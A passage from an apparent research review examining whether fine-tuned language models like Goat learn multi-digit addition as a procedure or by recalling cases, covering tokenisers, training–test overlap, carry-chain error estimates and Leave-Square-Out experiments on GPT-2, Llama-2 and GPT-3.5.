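#### Unlearnable by this training

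Liu and Low suspect that whether a model can learn a task depends on how complex the underlying pattern is and how much working memory the task needs, but they say the reason is not yet fully understood. They also note that a task LLaMA can learn may be unlearnable for another model.

A recent experiment supports the view that "unlearnable" describes the training rather than the network. In Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), *Don't Train It, Write It*, an AI agent wrote new attention heads and neurons into Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about a fifth as many parameters as LLaMA 7B, without training it. The agent could run the model only on numbers of up to six digits, but the edited model multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits directly and got every test problem right at the lengths the agent had never run. LoRA training with a comparable number of examples reached 1.3% accuracy on the same lengths.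 The added parts do some calculations at unusually high precision, which an ordinary fine-tuned model would not have. Even so, a model of this kind can multiply long numbers without written steps if it has the right weights.

### Was it the tokeniser?

Liu and Low attribute Goat's success mainly to LLaMA's tokeniser, which splits numbers into single digits. Many other tokenisers are less consistent. In Liu and Low's examples, the tokeniser of Pythia, an open family of models, keeps 74 whole, splits 748 into 7 and 48, and splits 7481 into 7 and 481. A network that reads such tokens has to learn each token's value and how many digits it contains.

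To test the explanation, Liu and Low fine-tuned Bloom, OPT, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia on Goat's dataset with the same training settings. All of them struggled, and even on addition their loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) was significantly higher than LLaMA's. The paper gives no table of accuracies for these models.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the models also differ from LLaMA in pretraining data, design and size, and training settings that suit LLaMA may not suit the others. Their losses aren't directly comparable either. Loss is an average per token, so a model with larger tokens would show a higher loss even if it were just as good at adding. If a model gives each correct digit a probability of 90%, its loss on a one-digit token is about 0.11. An equally good prediction of a three-digit token has a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%, and a loss of about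 0.32.

Bloom also doesn't fit the explanation well, because in Liu and Low's examples it splits numbers at exactly the same places as GPT-4, which added two 16-digit numbers very well. ChatGLM would have been a cleaner test, since its tokeniser, like LLaMA's, splits numbers into single digits. Liu and Low mention ChatGLM but leave testing it to future work.

#### What pretraining contributes

Differences in pretraining could account for part of LLaMA's lead. Nogueira and colleagues compared versions of T5 with and without pretraining on 15-digit addition, with the place value written after each digit and the answer in reverse. After 1,000 examples, the pretrained model got 99.3% right and the other got none. With unlimited data on numbers of up to 60 digits, the pretrained models still needed only about a tenth as many examples to reach 100%.

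Nogueira and colleagues tested whether their pretrained model was relying on sums it had already read by repeating the experiment in base 19, in which hardly anyone writes sums. The model still reached 97.6%, so pretraining must have given it something more general than a stock of decimal answers. Liu and Low accurately describe their training of LLaMA as "supervised fine-tuning alone", but that description doesn't cover how much pretraining had already prepared the model.

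#### Changing the tokens and keeping the model

A better way to test the tokeniser is to vary it within a single model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* with Pythia, one of the families that had failed in Liu and Low's comparison. They bypassed its tokeniser and gave the model numbers with one, two or three digits per token, which amounts to writing them in base 10, base 100 or base 1000. The models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the training sets from about 8,000 to 524,000 examples, and the operands had up to ten digits.

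Models that started from random weights needed less data with single-digit tokens at every size. Zhou and colleagues say this is because there are only ten such tokens, so the model gets far more practice with each one than with any of the thousand three-digit tokens. When they fine-tuned the pretrained models, the three forms gave very similar results on addition. They say Pythia's pretraining with multi-digit tokens probably reduced the advantage of single digits.

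This is evidence against the idea that a model needs one token per digit. Tokenisation may still matter, because all three forms are regular. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, the digits are grouped from the right, as in 2 929 747 175, so the tokens of two operands line up just as single digits do. The irregular splits that Liu and Low blamed never occur. If anything, Pythia's success with regular tokens supports a weaker version of their explanation, in which consistency matters but token size doesn't. However, the two studies used different data and training settings, so the tokens may not be the only reason Pythia did better in the second one.

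There is probably a limit to how large the tokens can be. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares two tokenisers for the addition of 6-digit numbers. The model learned useful properties of the numbers, such as their last digit and whether they are even, when each token held three digits, but it learned none of these when most 6-digit numbers were single tokens. A model can see each of a thousand tokens often enough to work out its value, but this is much harder with nearly a million.

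#### Reading numbers and writing them

Tokenisation affects the question and the answer separately. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (September 2026), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann tried to separate these effects by training small transformers from scratch on 3-digit addition. Some models read the operands digit by digit and others as whole numbers, and the format of the written answer varied in the same way. A model that writes 578 as one token chooses among a thousand options, and if it is wrong, the training signal doesn't show which digit caused the error. A model that writes 5, 7 and 8 separately makes three choices among ten and gets feedback on each.

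From the training curves, they conclude that the output tokens make the difference and the input tokens hardly matter. The accuracies of their best runs show a less tidy picture:

| | Writes single digits | Writes whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads single digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Reads whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Either change on its own recovers most of the lost accuracy, so reading single digits seems to help as well. LLaMA does both. However, the models in this experiment wrote their answers in reverse, so they didn't have to work out distant carries before writing the first digit. The results may not transfer to a model like Goat, which does.

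Consistent tokens clearly help a model learn addition, especially when examples are scarce. Liu and Low's stronger claim, that LLaMA's single-digit tokens are the main reason for Goat's success, remains unproven because their comparison does not isolate the effect of the tokeniser. In a survey of 120 recent papers on numeric reasoning, Baeumel and colleagues found that only about 10% report how their models split numbers, and that 69% compare models with different schemes without mentioning the difference. According to *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, nobody has yet systematically evaluated tokenisation as a remedy for poor arithmetic.

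### Later fine-tuning experiments

Several newer studies have trained models on direct sums in a similar way, usually as a baseline for another method. The closest is by Rivadeneira Quintero, who trained a LoRA on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits. Like LLaMA, Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits. The trained model got 91.5% of unseen sums of the same lengths right, and a version with 0.5 billion parameters got 81.5%. Both did very badly on numbers longer than those in training. These scores are lower than Goat's, but the models are much smaller and the training set is about a fortieth of the size, so the results are broadly in line with the 2023 result.

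Dietz and Klakow fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, on only 10,000 arithmetic problems. The model answered directly and solved 95% of the BIG-bench addition problems, which have at most five digits. Goat scored between 98% and 100% on the same tasks. Llama 3.1 scored only 22% on multiplication, so the gap between addition and multiplication reappears with a different tokeniser.

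Newer models can often add before fine-tuning starts, which has made it harder to tell what fine-tuning contributes in such experiments. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, which uses tokens of up to three digits, got 100% of a set of simple sums right without arithmetic-specific training. Gemma 2 9B, which uses a separate token for each digit, got 98.5%. Dietz and Klakow's baseline improved quickly as it learned the format of the questions, then stopped improving. They think the model probably already knew basic arithmetic from pretraining.

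### What Liu and Low concluded about generalisation

In their introduction, Liu and Low take their findings as a sign that the model can learn "the pattern" and handle questions it has not seen, "instead of purely memorizing the computation". They are more confident in the section on addition and subtraction, where they say the model captures the underlying patterns of these operations. They consider this evident because the model answered unseen test questions with near-perfect accuracy after training on a very small fraction of the possible questions.

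The subset was tiny, since even a million training sums would cover only about one in 10²⁶ of the possible pairs of 16-digit numbers. But for short sums, Liu and Low accept that some overlap between training and test questions is unavoidable.

Liu and Low also argue from the training itself. The model goes through the data only once, so it is almost never trained on the same long sum twice. The loss on each new batch is computed before the model learns from that batch, so it works like a continuous test on unseen questions. Liu and Low found that this loss stopped falling significantly after about a million examples. The argument is sound for long numbers, but the loss is an average over all the tokens, including the easy ones where the model only repeats the question. It can be very low while the model still fails on rare kinds of sums.

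Liu and Low never say what "the pattern" is. They don't claim that Goat follows the school method or any other algorithm, and they report that its accuracy drops on numbers with more than 16 digits. "Instead of purely memorising" also allows for some memorising. Their conclusion therefore rules out lookup for long sums, but Goat could have learned either a partial procedure or a full one. The 97.6% at 16D+16D doesn't settle which, because it lies between the scores that a two-column and a three-column carry rule would get. Goat could be using the three-column rule and making a few other mistakes, or it could be handling carries of any length and making slightly more mistakes.

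## Tests on random unseen sums, and overlap with training data

A model that only looked up memorised answers could hardly score higher than the share of test questions that also appear in its training data. Researchers call this repetition overlap or contamination. The share is easy to estimate for Goat because a program drew its training questions at random.

### How many sums the training data can cover

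If, as assumed earlier, a quarter of Goat's roughly one million questions were additions and the script chose the two operands independently, each of the 256 combinations of operand lengths got a little under 1,000 sums. 1D+1D, which has only 81 possible pairs of operands, got about as many as 16D+16D, which has about 8 × 10³¹.

Within one combination, some sums are likelier than others. A logarithmic scale favours small leading digits, so 10 + 10 turns up about 90 times as often as 99 + 99. If a sum turns up λ times on average, the chance that it turns up at least once is 1 − e^(−λ). Averaging this over all the sums of a given length gives the share that the training data should contain:

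| Sums | Possible pairs | Share in training, same order | Share in training, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D+1D | 81 | 99% | over 99% |
| 2D+2D | 8,100 | 11% | 19% |
| 3D+3D | 810,000 | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 5D+5D | 8.1 × 10⁹ | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 4 million |
| 16D+16D | 8.1 × 10³¹ | 1 in 8 × 10²⁸ | 1 in 4 × 10²⁸ |

The last column applies if the model treats 57 + 42 and 42 + 57 as the same sum. The assumed share of additions makes little difference. Even if all million questions had been additions, the data would have contained about a third of the two-digit sums and 0.5% of the three-digit ones. The additions inside Goat's written multiplications would also raise the figures a little.

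Liu and Low kept the BIG-bench questions out of their training data as far as possible, but they write that some overlap is unavoidable for small numbers. They are right about one-digit sums, which are so few that removing the test questions could leave almost nothing to train on. For two-digit sums, "unavoidable" seems too strong. The script could have replaced every test question with another sum, unless BIG-bench used most of the 8,100 possible sums.

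Either way, overlap with the fine-tuning data can't explain Goat's scores beyond one digit. Goat scored 100% on two-digit sums, where lookup alone would have given it between 11% and 19%, and 99.4% on three-digit sums, where lookup would have given it well under 1%. Liu and Low's separate run on 8-digit addition reached near-perfect accuracy, although its 100,000 training sums covered only one in 81 billion of the possible pairs. That result leads to the same conclusion without any assumption about the mix of questions.

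LLaMA's pretraining text could also have included some sums. Two-digit sums are common in ordinary writing, so recall may well have helped with those, but it can't have helped with sums of 16-digit numbers. Even if every one of five trillion tokens began a different sum of two 16-digit numbers, the text would contain only about one in 10¹⁹ of all such sums.

Goat went through its data only once, so its training loss also served as a running test on unseen sums. On a second pass, a falling loss could also have reflected recall of sums it had already seen. The command in Liu and Low's code repository sets aside no questions for validation.

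### Searching for test questions in the training data

Most language models learn arithmetic from text that wasn't generated to teach it, so researchers can't calculate how many test sums appear in the training data and have to search for them. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 (0.8%). The largest GPT-3 model got about 80% of three-digit additions right when its prompt contained worked examples, so recalling those exact strings could explain at most about 1% of its correct answers. The search would have missed sums in other forms, such as two numbers stacked in a column or a row in a table.

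Dalton ran a similar search for Olmo 3 in 2026, covering 2,581,998 records from the public data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The test had 98 different equations at each of three lengths. An equation counted as found if the exact sum occurred in a question or together with its answer. Dalton found 76 of the two-digit equations, one of the four-digit ones and none of the six-digit ones.

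These counts limit how many answers the model could have looked up, but they don't show that it looked up any. Olmo 3 may compute 42 + 57 even if that sum was in its training data. Its accuracy falls along with the overlap, from at least 97.7% on two-digit sums to between 60% and 73% on six-digit sums, depending on the stage of training. (These figures combine direct answers with answers that follow written steps.) Recall would produce such a fall, but so would the greater difficulty of adding longer numbers. At six digits there is no overlap, yet the model still gets most sums right, so it can't have recalled those answers from equations in its post-training data.

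The single four-digit match is 9999 + 1 = 10000, the most obvious example of a long carry chain. A researcher who tests carry chains with familiar cases like this may be testing recall. Dalton's problems included a group of 16 at each length in which a carry passes through every column. The models got 96.8% to 100% of these right, more than in any other group.

That result may rest on very few different sums. Dalton began with 128 problems at each length, and removing duplicates left exactly 98 at each. Random six-digit sums would almost never repeat, so some of the specially constructed groups probably consist mostly of repeats. If the long-chain group is one of them, its high score is weak evidence of how the models handle carry chains in general.

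Dalton also designed a comparison that doesn't depend on searching, pairing the original equations with 1,084 rewritten ones that have the same answer and the same carries. For example, 2647 + 3358 and 2648 + 3357 both give 6005, with carries in the same places. A model that computes its answers should do about equally well on both versions, while one that recalls them should do worse on whichever version is rarer in its training data. The paper doesn't report how the models did on this comparison. The method would work poorly for two-digit sums, because the rewritten versions would often be in the training data too.

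Neither of Dalton's tests shows whether an equation appeared in Olmo 3's pretraining data. The search covered only post-training data, and the comparison of rewritten equations doesn't involve any training data. The search for GPT-3 did include pretraining text, since that model had no later training stage. Dalton also points out that a search for exact matches can't show whether related examples taught the model reusable patterns.

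### What a high score leaves open

A partial procedure can also do well on random unseen sums. The one-column carry rule of Baeumel and colleagues, for example, can be extended to look k columns to the right. It then has to guess only if all k of those columns sum to 9, which happens with probability 0.1ᵏ, and about half of the guesses are wrong. The chance of an error is therefore about

0.5 × 0.1ᵏ

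for each answer digit with more than k columns to its right. When both operands have 16 digits, 16 − k answer positions are affected, including the possible 17th digit. For k = 2, that makes about 14 × 0.005, or 7% of the sums wrong.

| Columns considered (k) | Error rate per affected digit | Share of 16D+16D sums wrong | Random sums needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% | 4 |
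| 2 | 0.5% | 7% | 43 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.7% | about 460 |
| 4 | 0.005% | 0.06% | about 5,000 |
| 6 | 0.00005% | 0.0005% | about 600,000 |

This is an illustrative calculation for an imagined model that makes no other mistakes. A real model does make other mistakes, so seeing an error isn't enough. One would have to check whether the errors fall where a carry has travelled a long way. Liu and Low give no breakdown of Goat's errors by carry chain, which leaves only the totals to compare:

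| Sums | Errors with k = 2 | Errors with k = 3 | Goat's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D+3D | 0.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 4D+4D | 1.0% | 0.05% | 1.7% |
| 5D+5D | 1.5% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 8D+8D | 3.0% | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 16D+16D | 7% | 0.7% | 2.4% |

Goat can't be using the two-column rule, because it makes only about a third as many errors on 16-digit numbers as that rule would. The three-column rule would produce almost no errors on four-digit numbers, so most of Goat's errors there must have another cause. Goat's error rate rises by 0.7 percentage points between four and 16 digits, close to the 0.6 that the three-column rule would add. That match is only weak evidence for the three-column rule, since with 1,000 questions chance would shift a score by about half a percentage point.

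#### How little the training data contain about long chains

Few of Goat's training sums required using digits much more than three or four columns away. Under the same assumptions as before, its 250,000 additions contain about 2,000 runs of three or more columns that each sum to 9, but only about 15 runs of five or more and one or two of six or more.

Mistakes on such runs also have almost no effect on the loss. Suppose a model is certain of every digit except those with three columns summing to 9 immediately to their right. For those, it gives each of the two possible digits a probability of one half. The loss on each of these uncertain digits is about 0.69, but only about one occurs in every 77 sums of two 16-digit numbers. Averaged over all the digits of the answers, the extra loss is about 0.0005. A model that gave every correct digit a probability of 99% would have a loss of 0.01, roughly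 20 times as much. A training curve can therefore look flat while the model still guesses on long carry chains.

The model may still handle carries across more than three columns, since a network may learn a general way of passing carries along and apply it to chains longer than any it has seen. Neither the training loss nor a score on random sums would show whether the model had done this.

#### Could the model be recalling fragments?

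A model might also look up pieces of sums, storing an answer digit for every pattern of digits a few columns wide. The training data contain each of the 10,000 possible two-column patterns about 120 times. About 60% of the million three-column patterns should occur at least once, but fewer than 1% of the 100 million four-column patterns should.

A model that finds each answer digit by looking two columns ahead needs patterns three columns wide. Even a complete table of these patterns would get only about 93% of 16-digit sums right, and the training data contain only some of them. A complete table of four-column patterns would get more than 99% right, but the training data contain hardly any of those. A plain table of patterns therefore can't explain Goat's 97.6% accuracy.

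The model could do better if it treated 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 as the same case, or if it recognised when the next column already settles the carry. Either would greatly reduce the number of patterns it has to learn. Either would also make the method partly a procedure, because the model would be using the column sums that determine carries, not just matching digits.

#### A contest with a 99% threshold

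The investment firm Paradigm describes a contest for models that add, in which each entry answers 10,000 random sums and 10 edge cases, such as long carry chains. An entry needs 99% accuracy to qualify, so it can make about 100 mistakes. If the numbers had 16 digits, a model using the three-column rule would get about 65 of the random sums wrong, so it could also fail all 10 edge cases and still qualify. The edge cases would be much more informative if the contest reported their score separately.

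### Can correct answers certify a model?

Deliberately chosen questions can expose a weakness that random ones miss, but there may be no list of questions that proves a model always adds correctly. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis studied how long such a list would have to be. They start from a set of candidate functions, including the target, such as correct addition. A list of questions with their answers is a certificate if the target is the only candidate that fits all of them. The length of the shortest certificate therefore depends on which other candidates are in the set.

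Their main theorem concerns circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. It applies to any function that such a circuit can compute with s gates and a depth of at least 2. If the candidates include all circuits of the same depth with s + 1 gates, a certificate for the function needs a question for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, where n is the number of input bits.

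In the proof, the extra gate can detect one particular input and make the circuit's output wrong for that input only. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call the altered circuit a deceiver. There is one deceiver for each of the 2ⁿ inputs, and asking about an input exposes only the deceiver that fails on it, so exposing them all takes 2ⁿ questions.

The same argument applies to an idealised transformer whose attention goes entirely to the best-matching tokens. Building the deceivers requires one more attention head in the last layer and six more numbers in each token's vector. Some functions that have short certificates among the original transformers need exponentially long ones among these slightly larger transformers.

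If the list only has to keep the error rate below a fixed level, such as 1%, its length need only grow as a power of n. But an error rate of 1% over all pairs of 16-digit numbers still means about 8 × 10²⁹ wrong answers. If the number of wrong answers may grow only as a power of n, the list must again be exponentially long.

The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks that add every pair correctly except one, and there is no obvious reason why training on random sums would. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether training narrows the possibilities enough to make certification easier. If Goat hasn't learned to add correctly in general, a systematic flaw such as limited lookahead is more plausible, and a few well-chosen sums could expose it. But this relies on an assumption about what networks tend to learn, which Goat's correct answers alone can't establish.

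#### An experiment with models that passed every check

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers, with about 205,000 parameters each, to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. For each pair of numbers, the data contain the correct sum and every version of it with one wrong bit. They also trained the models to predict the true sum bits, the column sums and the carries.

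The researchers kept a model only if it made no errors on two fixed checks, one drawn from the training data and one from separate validation data. At 12 bits, the two checks together contained 560,000 questions. The researchers collected 150 such models at each of three lengths, then tested each model on every question about the held-out number pairs.

| Length of the numbers | Questions in the final test | Models with errors | Median errors in those models |
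|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

The errors are rare. The worst 12-bit model made 292, or about one in 200,000 questions. Some of the increase with length may come from the design of the experiment. Each check used at most 20,000 pairs of numbers, while the number of possible pairs grew 256-fold from 8 to 12 bits, which made the check easier to pass by luck.

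At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models failed on the same question in the final test, so a tester who already knew where the errors were would need ten questions to expose all ten models. A tester drawing questions at random from the test would need 3,010,601, nearly 96% of the total, for a 95% chance of exposing them all. This figure is so high mainly because at least one model made only a single error.

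The errors weren't spread evenly. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis looked at a subset of the test made up of the correct sums and the versions with a mistake in one of the three highest bits. At 10 bits, this subset is a third of the test but contains 90% of the distinct questions that at least one model got wrong. Carries can also travel furthest to reach those high bits, although the researchers don't sort the errors by carry chain. One of the faulty 12-bit models made no errors in the subset, so testing on it alone would have missed that model.

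#### How recognising a sum differs from writing one

Recognising a correct answer to a sum can be much easier than writing one, because the proposed answer reveals the carries. A model can therefore check each column using the neighbouring column, without following a carry across many columns. When a model writes an answer backwards, the digits it has already written reveal the carries in the same way.

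The models in this experiment couldn't use that shortcut. They computed the sum bits with the proposed answer hidden and compared the two afterwards, so most of the work resembled writing a sum. But they differed from Goat in three ways: they produced all the bits in parallel, while Goat writes decimal digits one after another; they were trained directly on the carries, while Goat learned only from finished sums; and they had no pretraining, while Goat began as a general language model. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how often a model like Goat has hidden errors. It shows, however, that trained networks can pass hundreds of thousands of checks without a mistake and still not add correctly in every case.

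Goat gets about one in 42 of the 16-digit sums wrong, so there is no need to search for hidden errors. It matters more which sums it gets wrong. To distinguish the three-column rule from a full procedure, someone could construct 100 sums of 16-digit numbers in which the first digit depends on whether a carry crosses five columns, with a carry in half of them. The three-column rule would get about 50 right, while a full procedure with Goat's usual error rate would get about 98. Only about one in 9,000 random sums has a run of at least five columns that each sum to 9, so finding 100 of them by chance would take roughly 900,000 questions.

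## Tests that remove a whole region of sums from training

A random test sum of two-digit numbers nearly always has close neighbours in the training data. The four sums next to 42 + 57, for example, are 41 + 57, 43 + 57, 42 + 56 and 42 + 58. If training covers a random 70% of all two-digit sums, the chance that all four are missing is under 1%. A test for case-based answering therefore has to remove the neighbours from training as well.

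### The Leave-Square-Out test

Hu and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and withheld the 441 in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI, on the other 9,559 sums to give answers directly. For comparison, they also fine-tuned GPT-2 on a random 70% of all the sums and tested it on the rest.

GPT-2 got 100% of the test sums right when it was trained on a random split. When the square was left out of training, it did well near the square's edges and failed in the middle, a pattern that Hu and colleagues call a hole. The training set without the square was larger than the random one, so a shortage of examples can't be the reason. Holes also appeared in addition modulo 113, addition in base 9, the formula a + 2b + 3, and a word problem about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits.

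The researchers ruled out several simple explanations for the hole. There was still a hole when they moved the square, and when they repeated some training sums so that every number and digit came up equally often. GPT-2 went through its small table 100 times, but the hole was already clear after about four passes, so the later passes didn't cause it. After one or two passes, the model got most sums wrong both inside and outside the square. Even so, several passes over fewer than 10,000 sums encourage memorising much more than Goat's single pass over a million questions does.

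The scoring may slightly exaggerate how badly the model does on the removed sums. Hu and colleagues sampled ten answers per sum from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% would score about 60% with sampling, but 100% with the usual method. Sampling can't explain the failures on sums that the model almost never gets right.

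With a square of side 10 instead of 20, GPT-2 again got everything right, but its accuracy fell as the side grew to 30 and 40. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needs training sums close to the ones it is tested on. When they extended the table to numbers up to 199 and then 499, the model still failed on sums inside the square. But they also enlarged the square in proportion, to sides of 40 and 100, so the sums in the middle were further from the nearest training sum. The experiment therefore leaves open whether more data would help if the square stayed the same size.

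### Could a learner have filled the gap?

The test would be unfair if the missing sums were impossible to work out from the others. For addition, they aren't. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) points out that an addition table is a matrix of rank 2, because each entry is a number that depends only on the row plus a number that depends only on the column. Three entries outside the square are therefore enough to find one inside it:

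50 + 50 = (50 + 10) + (10 + 50) − (10 + 10) = 60 + 60 − 20 = 100

A network can also fill such a gap in practice. *FANformer* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on modular addition and a + 2b + 3 with two pretrained models of about a billion parameters. Both learned their training sums almost perfectly, but OLMo-1B, an ordinary transformer, had a hole where accuracy dropped to nearly zero. FANformer-1B, whose attention layers include sine and cosine functions, had no obvious hole.

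GPT-2's difficulty may have come partly from the way it reads numbers. *Integer tokenization is insane* reports that every whole number up to 521 has its own token, and *bpe blues +* finds that one- and two-digit numbers are still single tokens after a space. GPT-2 therefore received each operand as one token and most likely produced each answer as one token too, so it had no separate digits to add column by column. Its tokens do carry some information about digits, however. *Convergent Evolution* reports that a simple classifier can read a number's last digit almost perfectly from GPT-2's internal representation of its token. Still, GPT-2's difficulty with the removed sums is weak evidence about LLaMA, which reads numbers digit by digit.

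#### Two different networks

Earlier researchers trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 and concluded from its internals that it had learned an algorithm that turned numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometry. Hu and colleagues used the same network and training settings but withheld a square containing 8% of the addition table, and all five of their networks had holes. They conclude that even learning a general algorithm depends on seeing similar cases.

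That conclusion is about how networks learn, and it doesn't settle how a finished network gets its answers. The network trained without the square has different weights from the one trained on a random split. The gap may have led the first to learn a poor substitute for the algorithm, while the second learned the algorithm itself. Hu and colleagues' behavioural definition counts both as case-based. For a model like Goat, whose training sums were spread across all lengths, another network's failure on a removed region shows only what could have gone wrong in the model's training.

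### Written steps and missing digit facts

Hu and colleagues next trained GPT-2 to write out column addition before answering. This greatly improved accuracy for squares of side 20 or more, and accuracy no longer fell sharply as the square grew. The remaining errors formed triangles, whose long edges followed the lines where the units or the tens begin to carry.

Their explanation is that the model could carry out only the digit steps it had seen. Adding 47 and 48 requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. This step never occurred in training, because every sum with a 4 in both tens places lies inside the square and no carry ever enters the units column. The model could add 42 and 43, because it had often seen 4 + 4 in the units column, without a carry. It failed on 57 + 58, which requires 5 + 5 + 1 in the tens column.

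Of the 441 sums withheld in the square, 180 need a tens step with a carry that occurs nowhere in training. Another 220 need a tens step with a pair of digits that appears in training only in the units column. The other 41, in which at least one number is 60, need nothing new. Shintani (2026) notes in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* that training on all two-digit sums leaves no such gaps.

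This makes the result hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues say training must supply whatever a rule learner needs, and they made sure every token in the test also appeared in training. But in written addition the digit steps are the unit rules, so a model that applies every step it has seen and fails on the others nearly meets their definition of rule-based reasoning. Such a model cannot work out 4 + 4 + 1 from 4 + 4, which a person would find easy.

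Moving the square doesn't solve the problem, because any 21 consecutive numbers include a complete set of ten with the same tens digit, such as 50 to 59. A square of that width therefore always removes every sum with at least one pair of tens digits. The square of side 10, which runs from 45 to 55, doesn't remove any pair completely. GPT-2's direct answers were perfect there, which could be because training included close neighbours or because it included every digit step. The models with written steps did worse than the direct ones on this small square, although training contained every step they needed, so missing steps can't explain all the failures.

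### Larger models and the hole that disappeared

Hu and colleagues ran a larger test with Llama-2-7B, which has a separate token for each digit. They used base 9, in which 8 + 1 = 10, because the pretrained model could already do some decimal addition. To exclude the effects of pretraining, they first trained the model from random weights. It answered 30.2% of the sums in the withheld square correctly, compared with 92% of the test sums when the split was random.

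Since 92% accuracy after 500 passes suggested overfitting, Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with numbers up to 699 (in decimal) and withheld a square of side 140. The model reached 100% accuracy with a random split but still failed on a large part of the withheld square. It usually went wrong when both numbers had a 4 in the hundreds place. In base 9, it correctly gave 788 for 400 + 388, but it gave 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400. For 400 + 401 it gave 501, and for 400 + 402 it gave 502. They say that the model was relying on closely related sums.

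The digits suggest a different explanation. In base 9, the withheld square runs from 341 to 516, which includes every number that starts with 4 but only some that start with 3 or 5. So 4 + 4 is the only pair of hundreds digits that never occurs in training, and the model usually failed on it. The last two digits of its answers were right in these examples. A model copying from 400 + 388 = 788 would also probably answer something near 788, not 500. The model seems to have learned a limited procedure, in which it had to learn 4 + 4 separately for each column and never learned it for the hundreds.

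This explanation fits the smaller experiment less well. The model got about 70% of the 441 withheld sums wrong, but only 81 of the 441 involve 5 + 5, the one pair of left-hand digits missing from training. Most of the errors must have another cause, perhaps including reliance on nearby sums.

#### Fine-tuning the pretrained model

When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition, the hole in accuracy disappeared. Accuracy fell along diagonals of sums with the same total, both inside and outside the square. This is their closest experiment to Goat, since both start from a pretrained LLaMA model with single-digit tokens. They accept that the result gives no evidence of case-based answering, but offer three reasons not to conclude that the model follows rules.

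One possibility is that the model depends on training sums outside the square, so a different split might bring the failure back. But allowing this explanation makes the hypothesis of case-based answering very hard to refute, because a hole would count as evidence for it and the absence of a hole would only mean that the experimenters removed the wrong sums. The hypothesis needs to specify in advance which sums the model depends on.

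They also suggest that the model may have seen base-9 sums in pretraining, or picked up biases there that suit the task. Leaked sums would weaken the test, because the square would no longer be new to the model. But the model would still be using a procedure if pretraining taught it to align columns and carry, and fine-tuning taught it to carry at 9 instead of 10.

Hu and colleagues' last argument is that the model hasn't learned rules that work at every length, because it did worse on longer numbers. It got 91.88% of four-digit sums right, 74.14% of five-digit sums and 51.46% of six-digit sums. The scores support this conclusion. Having more columns to get wrong doesn't fully explain the drop, because the implied accuracy per column also falls, from about 98% to 94% and then 90%.

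But 91.88% on four-digit sums is also hard to explain by case-based answering if the model had trained on numbers of at most three digits, because most of the test sums would have no numerically close sum in training. The model can't have been adding each column without carrying either, because that gives the right answer only when no column carries, which happens in fewer than one in ten of these sums. A partial procedure that becomes less reliable as the numbers get longer fits all three scores.

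#### Letters instead of digits

Hu and colleagues then replaced the base-9 digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. The fine-tuned model again learned its training sums almost perfectly, but the hole in its accuracy over the removed region returned. They argue that a model with a general ability to infer rules from examples should have learned addition with either set of symbols, and that pretraining had only given this model biases suited to ordinary digits.

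This is good evidence that the model's success depends on familiar digits, but not that it was answering from neighbouring sums when it had those digits. With letters, it could no longer use what it had already learned about the order and size of numbers, and had to learn the nine values along with the sums. It was then in nearly the same position as the model trained from random weights, which also had a hole. The tokeniser may have made the task harder, since its rule of one token per digit doesn't apply to letters.

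#### GPT-3.5

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for one pass on base-9 sums of numbers up to 699 in decimal. They withheld a square of side 300, or 18.5% of the table. The model got 97.51% of the withheld sums right, compared with 99.98% of the test sums after a random split. The errors were concentrated in a small area, which Hu and colleagues interpret as another hole and more evidence of case-based answering.

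The model's success on 97.51% of the withheld sums seems more important than its errors on the rest. Sums in the middle of the square are 150 away from the nearest training sum. In about 65% of the withheld sums, the two hundreds digits are a pair that never appears in that column in training. Even if all the errors were among those sums, the model got about 96% of them right. It could do this without receiving the digits separately, since GPT-3.5 encodes a three-digit number as one token, as Singh and Strouse note.

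Hu and colleagues suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. But if a training sum 150 away still counts as a similar case, we would expect the same results from case-based answering as from a procedure. To fix the holes in weaker models, they train them to recite the rule at each step, a method they tested mainly on longer numbers.

### Withheld regions in binary addition

Maltoni and Ferrara (2024), in *Arithmetic with language models*, ran a similar test and reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained two small transformers from random weights to add binary numbers from 0 to 127, written as seven bits with the units first. One has 701,000 parameters and an older encoder–decoder design, and the other, nanoGPT, has 298,000 parameters and the same general design as LLaMA. Each withheld set contained a quarter of the 16,384 possible sums.

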